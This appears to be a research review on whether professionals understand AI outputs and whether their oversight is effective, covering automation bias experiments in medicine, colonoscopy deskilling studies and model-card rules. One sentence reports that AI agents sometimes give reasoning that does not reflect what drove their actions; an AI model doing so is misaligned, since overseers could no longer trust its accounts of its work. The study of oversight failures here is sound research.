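# Human–AI collaboration in professional decisions: whether experts know how AI outputs arise, and whether human oversight is real

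## Background: how professionals and AI systems share decisions

Professionals in many fields now make decisions with the help of AI systems. A radiologist reads a scan on which software has marked a suspicious area. A lawyer edits a brief that a language model drafted. A software engineer approves changes proposed by an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. In most of these arrangements, the professional makes the final decision, and employers and regulators rely on them to catch the system's mistakes. Research on human–AI collaboration examines what professionals know about the system's output and whether their approval changes the result.

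### Licklider's partnership

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (March 1960), the American computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider set out an early plan for dividing decisions between people and computers. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle very rare situations and gaps where the program had no routine to follow. Computers would do the work that leads up to a decision, such as testing a hypothesis against data, running simulations and plotting graphs. They would also do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but with "a clearly secondary status" in those areas.

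Licklider expected the partnership between people and computers to be close because they are so different. People can change course when they learn something new, but they are slow and make errors. Computers are fast and accurate, but those of 1960 could only follow instructions worked out in advance. He also thought that most technical thinking was preparation. In 1957 he tracked his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. Once, he spent hours converting six sets of measurements to a common scale, then saw the answer in seconds. This evidence is thin because he observed only himself, as he admitted.

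He expected the partnership to be temporary, conceding that machines would probably outdo the human brain at most tasks one day. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would first be able to do much military thinking alone in 1980. That left perhaps five years to build the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

Licklider contrasted his plan with existing large control systems, which engineers had tried and failed to automate fully. The engineers had kept human operators for the functions they could not feasibly automate. Licklider wrote that these operators were there "more to help than to be helped".

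### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, analysed the position of operators like these in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that a designer who considers the operator unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator whatever the designer cannot work out how to automate. These remaining tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the operator gets little support for them. The operator has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it is not working.

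Taking over is hard for someone who has stopped practising. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Knowledge also fades, because people most easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a worry that the first people to supervise automated plants were relying on skills from years of manual control, and that their successors would never have those skills.

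The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must step in quickly has no time for this and acts on minimal information. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so an operator whose skills have declined needs more skill than normal.

Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Worse, the operator had been given what Bainbridge called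 "an impossible task". The computer was there because it made decisions better than the operator could, so the operator had no way to check them in real time and could judge only whether they looked acceptable.

Her remedies all had drawbacks. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on simulators. If they had to monitor the details of the computer's decisions, the computer would have to use methods and a pace they could follow, even if that made it somewhat less efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagreed with the computer could not retrace its steps to find where the disagreement began.

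Only some of this applies to professional work. A radiologist or a lawyer must act on one case after another, so the half-hour limit on watching an uneventful display does not apply directly. The problems of losing practice and not knowing what the system is doing seem more likely to apply. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them. They conclude that long use of such systems erodes the abilities needed to supervise them. This is a position paper, so the strength of its argument depends on how well experiments on missed errors and lost skill support it.

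### In, on and over the loop

The usual names for these arrangements come from control engineering. In a control loop, a sensor sends readings to a controller, the controller adjusts a motor or a valve, and the sensor then measures the effect and sends it back. A person who monitors or reprograms the controller is part of that loop. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object in *Humanwashing* that a decision system has no such loop, because its outcome does not routinely flow back to the many places its information came from. The objection is fair, but the terms remain in use, and regulators now define them.

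A *human in the loop* must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. In an example from the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* by Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission, a doctor uses AI to identify possible diagnoses of an unfamiliar condition, then makes the final diagnosis. A *human on the loop* watches a system that acts by itself, and can step in. In software, an engineer might follow a coding agent on a dashboard and intervene only on exceptions, as *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) describes.

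*Over the loop* has no agreed meaning. The PDPC uses it as another name for *on the loop*. DPEX Network's *‘Human-in-the-Loop’ Is Not a Magic Wand* uses it only for governance of the system as a whole, as when the partners of a law firm decide which documents an AI tool may review and check its error figures every quarter. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* do not use the term and list "human-in-command" alongside "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop".

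*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a cleaner test, based on what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision results, the person is a gate and therefore in the loop. If the decision goes ahead anyway, the person is a switch and therefore on the loop. A person is thus in the loop when the system waits for approval and on the loop when it allows a few seconds for a veto, though the two systems may look much alike on a screen. One person can hold both positions at once. For example, the driver of an automated car may have to confirm every lane change, while the car picks its own route unless the driver objects. Baum and Laux also describe "anticipatory" control on the loop, in which a person sets limits on what the system may do before it acts and later revises them in light of its behaviour.

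By this test, a person whose sign-off is required is in the loop, even if signing off has become routine. "In the loop" therefore describes a person's role in the process, and a reviewer who approves everything unread meets the test as fully as one who studies every case.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define *human oversight* as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce harm, and they judge its effectiveness by how much harm it prevents. The least demanding level is taking over when the system fails. Spotting the system's errors while it appears to work is harder, and the hardest level is combining the person and the system so that they do better together than either would alone.

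For now, human approval is the usual arrangement. Almost all practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described a human in the loop as today's default, and many expected to move people from in the loop to on the loop as confidence in the systems grew. Coding agents may be further along in this shift. In the public collection of agent set-ups that *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* examines, 36 per cent include human approval, mostly for destructive or financial actions, or for those that affect live or outside systems.

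### How people rely on a system

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. For example, a radiologist might adopt the software's rating of a mammogram without examining the image properly. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a police case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2017 the police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody, but they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS considers this a classic case of automation bias, but frequent agreement alone does not establish that, because officers would also agree often with a tool that was usually right.

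*Anchoring* is the tendency to make a judgement that is too close to the first answer one sees. A lawyer who reads an AI estimate that a claim is worth £200,000 before working out their own figure will tend to choose one closer to £200,000 than a colleague who never saw the estimate. Unlike automation bias, anchoring can affect even someone who examines the evidence, because the first answer affects how they weigh it.

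*Situation awareness* means perceiving what a system is doing, understanding it, and predicting what it will do next. An engineer who supervises a coding agent has it if she knows which files the agent has changed, why it changed them, and what it is about to run. Bainbridge's operators lacked this up-to-date knowledge of the system.

*Appropriate reliance* means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A lawyer relies appropriately on a research tool if he keeps the real precedents it found and strikes out the one it invented. *Overreliance* means following the AI when it is wrong. The override rate does not measure either one. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 95 right, and two reviewers each overturn five of its answers. If one reviewer overturns the five errors, all 100 final answers are correct. If the other overturns five correct answers,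 only 90 are correct, even though both reviewers have the same override rate.

### What "knowing how an output arose" can mean

Knowing how an AI output arises can mean three things: knowing how developers built and tested the system, which inputs, sources and steps it used in the case at hand, or what the model computed internally. A professional can have any of these kinds of knowledge without the others. These distinctions apply, for example, to a radiologist in an emergency department whose software has marked a region of a head CT scan as a possible haemorrhage and given it a probability score, a case Gaube and colleagues use to illustrate their framework.

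Information about building and testing concerns the tool in general. The radiologist might learn which hospitals and scanners supplied the training images, who labelled them, and how the tool performed on patients like hers. The PDPC asks organisations to keep records that trace where their data came from and how it changed. Test results affect how much she should trust the tool when it flags a scan. Suppose 50 in every 1,000 patients scanned have a haemorrhage, and the tool flags 90 per cent of scans with a haemorrhage and 10 per cent of scans without one. It will then flag 45 scans with a haemorrhage and 95 without, so only about a third of its flags are correct. A radiologist who knew only the 90 per cent figure could easily trust each flag far too much.

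Her knowledge of the case concerns how the software handled this patient's scan, including whether it processed all the slices and whether it used the patient's record or the image alone. If the lowest slices never reached the software, she can conclude nothing from the absence of a mark there. The EDPS points out that the output on the screen often depends on intermediate steps and choices the system has already made, including which data to treat as relevant. For a language model, the equivalent would be the documents it retrieved and the tools it called.

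The model's internal computation is harder to examine. The software turned pixel values into a score through a long chain of arithmetic, and the radiologist cannot tell whether the score was raised by fresh blood or by a harmless calcium deposit, which also shows up bright. The highlighted region marks a place on the scan but does not show which of these raised the score. A written explanation might not show this either, because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, AI agents sometimes give reasoning that does not reflect what drove their actions. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a model's account of its reasoning reflects what produced the answer.

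A radiologist may catch a false alarm without knowing how the AI produced it, because she has the scan and the training to read it. A caseworker who receives only a risk score, and cannot see the records behind it, has no such check and depends much more on knowing where the score came from.

Companies often present the human reviewer as the safeguard without discussing such differences. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer from the American research institute Data & Society, disputes OpenAI's suggestion that a human in the loop amounts to oversight. It argues that overseeing AI agents is "neither easy, nor natural" and that builders have to design the means for it. Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" to mean mentioning a human in the loop to make a system look safe, regardless of how much that person affects its decisions. Gaube and colleagues describe human oversight as a critical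 and perhaps final safeguard, but warn that a poor design gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to do so.

Some people argue that a competent professional with the authority to overrule an AI system will catch its errors, while others argue that the professional mostly signs off on the system's output without really checking it.

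## Whether professionals notice AI errors, and what long use does to their skill

Researchers can test these two views by making an AI system give wrong answers and recording whether the professionals using it notice. Most of these experiments come from medicine, where researchers can score each answer against a known diagnosis.

### A system that stops working

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether people notice when a reliable system starts to fail. Forty-eight participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They could replay each recording as often as they liked and saw two graphs of the sound. The researchers told them that the AI had classified 96 per cent of cases correctly in validation tests, a figure taken from published results for a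 real system, but had edited the AI's recommendations by hand to control how often it was wrong.

The recordings came in four blocks of ten. The AI was right about nine recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block the researchers also paired each sound with the graphs of a different recording, as a further sign that the system had broken down. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could change their minds. Asking people to answer first is a form of *cognitive forcing*, designing a system so that people think before they accept AI advice. All participants rated their confidence in each answer and, after every fifth recording, their trust in the system.

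Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. They rejected some of the bad advice, since they were right more often than the AI in each of the last three blocks, but they would probably have done better without it. Half of the participants gave their own answers before seeing the AI's. These unaided answers were about equally accurate in all four blocks, so the recordings had not become harder. From the second block onwards, accuracy with the AI was lower than the accuracy of these unaided answers. The researchers did not measure how well the other half did alone.

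In the first block, the participants must also have overruled the AI on some recordings that it had classified correctly, because they scored 81 per cent while the AI scored 90 per cent.

Few participants noticed that the system had become less reliable. Afterwards, six of the 48 (12.5 per cent) mentioned this without prompting, and 18 (37.5 per cent) reported a decline when asked directly about changes in the system. Two researchers classified these free-text answers and at first agreed only moderately, so the percentages are less certain than the accuracy scores.

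In the last block, participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer got 52 per cent of their final answers correct, against 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted that answering first would lead to better results. The AI was wrong about every recording in that block, so anyone who switched to its answer gave up a correct one. The gap between the groups may be partly chance, since each group had only 24 people and the block had only ten recordings.

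Participants began to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. Among those who answered first, confidence in their unaided answers had dropped measurably by the third block, although these answers were as accurate as before. Trust in the AI did not drop measurably until the fourth. Across all participants, confidence in the final answers fell from 3.39 to 3.04 on a five-point scale, and trust fell by a similar amount, from 3.40 to 3.03. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 per cent led people to question their own judgement instead of the system.

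The paper calls the participants physicians, but 37.5 per cent were final-year medical students and another 40 per cent were residents, who practise under supervision. The study found no effect of experience, but it included only 11 experienced doctors and could easily have missed such an effect. The participants had no patient to examine and almost no medical history to consult. They also had no other duties competing for their attention, which probably made the AI's errors easier to notice than they would be in a clinic.

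The failure was also unusually abrupt. A real malfunction might be slight or intermittent, which would make it harder to notice but leave more time to do so. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed to the decline. The researchers cannot separate the effect of the wrong advice in the last block from that of the mismatched graphs.

Poor performance can go unrecognised in hospitals too. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out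 that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge how a system performs across a whole hospital.

### Wrong advice on individual cases

Even a system that works well overall will be wrong about some cases. In an experiment published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings. The researchers had in fact chosen the suggestions themselves. To build up trust, they made all of the first ten correct, then planted 12 wrong ones among the remaining 40. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

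| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, and experience helped only when the suggestions were wrong. Even then, the most experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms. Sánchez notes that the suggestions were wrong far more often (12 in 40) than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. The experiment therefore shows that experts can be misled, but not how often this happens in practice.

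An AI can also mislead readers by leaving a cancer unmarked. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent when they worked alone and 39 per cent with the AI. The sample was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but the result suggests that readers treated unmarked areas as clear.

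Wrong advice from a language model can do similar harm. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers gave 44 physicians six written cases and let them consult ChatGPT if they wished. For a randomly chosen group, they planted serious errors in the model's answers to three of the cases. About 70 per cent of the physicians consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and those who received the flawed answers scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, even though all 44 had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The trial had no group of untrained physicians for comparison, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

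Doctors sometimes make the same mistake as an AI without copying it, because some cases mislead both. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports 51 simulated consultations in which physicians were shown a wrong AI diagnosis, and they gave that same diagnosis in 29 (57 per cent). In another 47, the AI was wrong but physicians could not see its answer, and they still made the same mistake in 19 (40 per cent). This suggests that most of the matching errors would have happened anyway. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect. Counting only how often physicians agreed with wrong advice would have greatly overstated the AI's influence.

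Some doctors resist bad advice fairly well. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, asked 228 US critical care physicians to make six difficult treatment decisions with an AI that performed poorly on complex cases. Physicians who received simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56 per cent of decisions, compared with the 32 per cent they would have reached by always following the AI. They therefore rejected or adapted much of the bad advice, but they may still have done worse than they would have alone. Participants in the heart-sound experiment also beat a failing AI while falling below their own unaided level.

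### Learning from results

In the experiments described so far, participants had to spot errors from the case itself. Professionals sometimes also find out later what happened to the patient. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors would use such evidence to correct an AI.

Doctors recruited through an online survey platform each saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70 per cent of treated patients and 20 per cent of untreated patients recovered, whichever label they had. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness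 for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates.

The doctors treated 89 per cent of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56 per cent of the others, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 for the first group and 51 for the second. Their treatment choices had made the labels look right. At these treatment rates, the average doctor would see about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others, only because more of the first group got the drug. The doctor would also leave only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how often they recovered without the drug.

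In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect. Seventy per cent of patients recovered with or without it, so the correct rating was zero. The doctors rated it 68 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the others. A lack of evidence cannot explain this as easily, because the doctors left about 19 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated on average and could see that most of them recovered anyway. Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern among members of the public in an earlier study.

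The experiment withheld most of what doctors normally know, such as how a disease develops and what else is wrong with the patient. Participants also did not know whether anyone had tested the AI. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following an official-looking classification may have been sensible for someone treating an unknown disease. They argue that this does not justify the effectiveness ratings, which doctors could have based on the recoveries they had just seen.

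### Why professionals follow wrong advice

One explanation is that people follow advice to save effort. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites an argument by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or think hard about what they have. It also describes an older study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong reading of a heart trace in a quarter of cases. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to check.

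Some kinds of AI output are harder to check than others. A doctor can check a spot that software marks on an image by looking at it, but Sánchez argues that checking a language model's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one from scratch. This could also explain why doctors sometimes fail to benefit from good advice. In an earlier trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with the model had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, although the model scored 92 per cent on its own. The trial did not test the reason for this, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

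Saving effort cannot be the whole explanation. In the heart-sound experiment, half of the participants listened and answered before they saw the AI's advice, yet they still abandoned correct answers because of it. Their falling confidence supports the explanation that they did not trust their own answers. The mammogram experiment fits this explanation too, since the very experienced radiologists, who presumably had more reason to trust their own reading, were misled least. The effect may not be specific to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human expert.

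A third possibility is that following the AI was reasonable given what participants knew. Suppose a doctor is right about 75 of 100 heart sounds, an AI is right about 96, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 27 recordings. The AI will be right about 24 of these and the doctor about three, so a doctor who always defers to the AI will do far better than one who never does. AI support also helped in MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 women. Sánchez reports that readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support, against 5.0 with standard reading.

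This reasoning stops working when the AI gets worse. If its accuracy falls to 60 per cent, the same doctor will disagree with it on 45 recordings in 100 and be right about 30 of them. But the change is hard to see in a few cases. In a block of ten recordings, the doctor would expect to disagree with the AI about three times when it is 90 per cent accurate, and four or five times when it is 60 per cent accurate. When the AI is wrong every time, the doctor would expect to disagree seven or eight times. That should arouse suspicion, because even someone who was only guessing would disagree with an accurate AI only about five times. Reasonable trust can therefore explain why participants were slow to notice the early decline, but it explains much less about the final block.

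Professionals may not know how much they defer. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* reports interviews with trainee general practitioners in Germany, one of whom said of an AI answer, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it". Most of the trainees insisted that the decision stayed with the doctor, though three recalled cases in which an answer had come close to swaying them too much. Reported trust can also differ from behavior. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes a pilot experiment, mostly with nurses, in which participants said they trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study in which 223 dermatologists classifying images relied little on AI, and relied more on its correct advice than on its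 wrong advice.

### Polyp detection when the AI is off

A professional who relies on AI may also become worse at working without it. This loss of unaided ability after long use of automation is called *deskilling*, and most of the direct evidence for it comes from colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen in real time. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

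Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from AI-free days in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the software.

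The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 colonoscopies) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience. Most of them found adenomas less often than before, and the rate fell at all four centres. Budzyń and colleagues told The Hospitalist that they had expected a small effect at most.

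The timing is a serious problem for this comparison. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found a drop, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. They also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, so they could not check whether the busier doctors were hurrying.

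The results with the AI switched on add to this doubt. In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of colonoscopies, which was also below the earlier unaided rate of 28.4 per cent, though not significantly. If the AI helped at all, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that using AI lowers doctors' unaided performance, and that earlier trials may therefore have exaggerated the AI's benefit by comparing it with the work of unaided doctors whose performance had already declined.

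Chance may also have enlarged the drop, which was greatest at the centre with the highest starting rate, down 12 points from 39.7 per cent. An unusually high rate often falls back towards the average by itself. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed. These adenomas matter most for cancer risk, but they were too rare for a firm conclusion.

Even if the drop was real, it may have been a lapse of attention rather than a loss of skill. Doctors with decades of practice are unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma within three months, especially while still doing many colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when the AI was off. Such a lapse might disappear more quickly than a loss of skill.

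A Norwegian trial supports the idea that any effect is temporary. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

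| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error still allows for a fall of about five percentage points. Several of the inexperienced doctors did few colonoscopies in the last phase, and they had gained many months of extra practice by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

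Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference from Poland to when the doctors were measured. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. But the Norwegian trial may also have been unable to detect a drop like the one in Poland. It did not count polyps under 5 millimetres, and small adenomas may account for most of the Polish drop, since the rate of advanced adenomas held steady. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it.

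Studies disagree on whether AI helps experienced doctors perform colonoscopies. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports a US study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in which AI helped doctors at every skill level. heise online's *Colonoscopy study* describes a randomised trial in German private practices that found no measurable benefit for experienced doctors. If deskilling depends on how much doctors rely on the AI, it could differ between these settings.

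The Japanese study *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its endoscopy units. Doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline, and those who already found many adenomas kept improving. As in Poland, these doctors worked both with and without AI during the same period, so continued exposure does not always lower unaided performance. Pedersen and colleagues caution that three years is long enough for ordinary learning to mask a harmful effect.

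These studies do not establish that AI erodes doctors' skill. The Polish result is a reason to look for such an effect, but two longer studies did not find one, and none of the three had a comparison group of doctors who never used AI.

### Possible remedies

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American in 2026 that there was "no established solution against deskilling". The most common proposal is regular work without the AI, much like Bainbridge's suggestion that operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift. The Polish centres were already doing this for research purposes. Their doctors did 47 per cent of the later colonoscopies in the study without AI, and detection fell in those procedures. The Japanese centre also mixed work with and without AI and saw no decline. Neither study compared different amounts of unaided work, so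 nobody knows how much would be enough.

There is even less evidence for rotation, in which professionals work without the AI for weeks or months at a time. The closest to a test is the last phase of the Norwegian trial, in which doctors did about as well after the AI was removed as before it was introduced, but no comparison group kept the AI. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work both with and without AI, in random order.

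Professionals could also practise by answering before they see the AI's advice. This takes more time, and it did not improve accuracy in an experiment by Schlicker and colleagues. They suggest that it may still preserve diagnostic skill, but they did not test this. Sánchez proposes regular checks of how well clinicians work without AI. These could reveal a decline but would not prevent one, and Sánchez says that they still need testing. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026), which offers guidance for the specialists who carry out ultrasound scans, notes calls for training that preserves the ability to work without AI. This is a professional recommendation, not evidence that such training works.

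Pedersen and colleagues recommended giving AI mainly to trainees and early-career doctors, because they gained most from it in the Norwegian trial. This recommendation could conflict with Bainbridge's worry about successors who never acquire manual skills. All the inexperienced doctors in the trial had already done at least 100 colonoscopies, so the results cannot show what happens to people who learn with AI from the start.

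The evidence is slightly better on how to help professionals notice wrong advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training were given six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT, with serious errors planted in three of the answers. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each answer, based on scores from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot show which of the two additions helped. The traffic light also depends on the other models detecting the error, which may be easier with planted mistakes than with natural ones that several models share.

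In an interview for DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026), Aranzazu Vinas recommended training in critical thinking, which she said had reduced the tendency to see cause and effect where there is none. The doctors in her experiments made this mistake about the useless drug. Her own experiments did not test whether this training helps doctors catch an AI's errors.

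## Documents that tell professionals how a system was built and tested

The experiments on missed errors suggest that professionals learn little about a system's reliability from the few cases they see. The most direct remedy is to tell them in advance how reliable it is. A *model card* is a short standard document that describes an AI system's purpose, training data, test results and known weaknesses. It does not explain any particular answer.

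### What a model card contains

The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) in North Carolina wrote an early medical document of this kind, the "Model Facts" label, for a model called Sepsis Watch. DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* updates the label to match a list of 31 items in a US federal rule. The table below shows a similar but shortened card for an invented sepsis predictor.

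| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | A score from 0 to 100, updated hourly, with an alert at 60 |
| Developer and funding | A health-record company, from its own funds |
| Intended use | Prompting staff to examine adults on general wards for sepsis |
| Out-of-scope use | Children, intensive care, ruling sepsis out |
| Inputs | Age, vital signs, blood tests |
| Training data | 180,000 admissions to three city teaching hospitals, 2017–2021 |
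| External validation | 20,000 admissions to a fourth teaching hospital, where 6% of patients had sepsis |
| Performance in validation | Alerts for 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without |
| Known limits | Alerts for 25% of kidney patients without sepsis |
| Maintenance | Developer repeats the tests every year |

A doctor can learn from this card, but not from an alert, that the tool misses one septic patient in five, so the absence of an alert should not reassure her much. She can also learn that she should not use the tool on children.

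She can also estimate how often the tool's alerts are right, but only if she knows how common sepsis is where she works. At the validation hospital, 60 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis, and about one alert in three was correct. Suppose she works at a community hospital where only 20 in 1,000 have it. If the tool still flags 80 per cent of patients with sepsis and 10 per cent of those without, it will flag 16 patients with sepsis and 98 without, so only about one alert in seven will be correct. Those rates may not hold at her hospital, which may treat different patients and order blood tests less often, and only a local test could show whether they do.

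What a system predicts can matter as much as its accuracy. In a letter defending model cards, the California Department of Justice (2026) recounts a case that researchers described in *Science* in 2019. US hospitals and insurers used an algorithm to choose patients for extra care, and it treated high health costs as a sign of great medical need. Black patients had less access to care and therefore cost less, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. A model card stating that the algorithm predicted costs might have revealed this where accuracy figures would not, but only to a reader who knew why costs and need can differ.

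### The US rule on model cards and its repeal

The United States tried to make such information standard. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies the software that hospitals and doctors use for patient records. Its HTI-1 rule, finalised in late 2023 and published in January 2024, required developers of certified software to provide 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied, including its funding, intended use, training data, external validation and maintenance schedule.

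The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health-technology association, gives the end of 2024 as the deadline. Users had to be able to get a plain-language description by seeing it on the screen itself, clicking through to it or following a link. The rule applied to a wide range of tools, and its definition of a predictive tool did not depend on the tool's level of risk or intended use, according to DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023).

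Developers also had to check their tools for risks such as unreliability, unfairness and poor security, and to reduce those risks. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) says the two duties together were the closest the country had come to requiring model cards.

Certification is voluntary, but almost all non-federal acute care hospitals and about three in four office-based doctors used certified software, according to a 2022 ONC report cited in the California letter. The rule therefore reached most of American medicine, but it did not cover most medical AI, only the tools that record-software companies supplied with their products. A hospital that bought a sepsis model from a company outside the certification programme had no right to a card under HTI-1.

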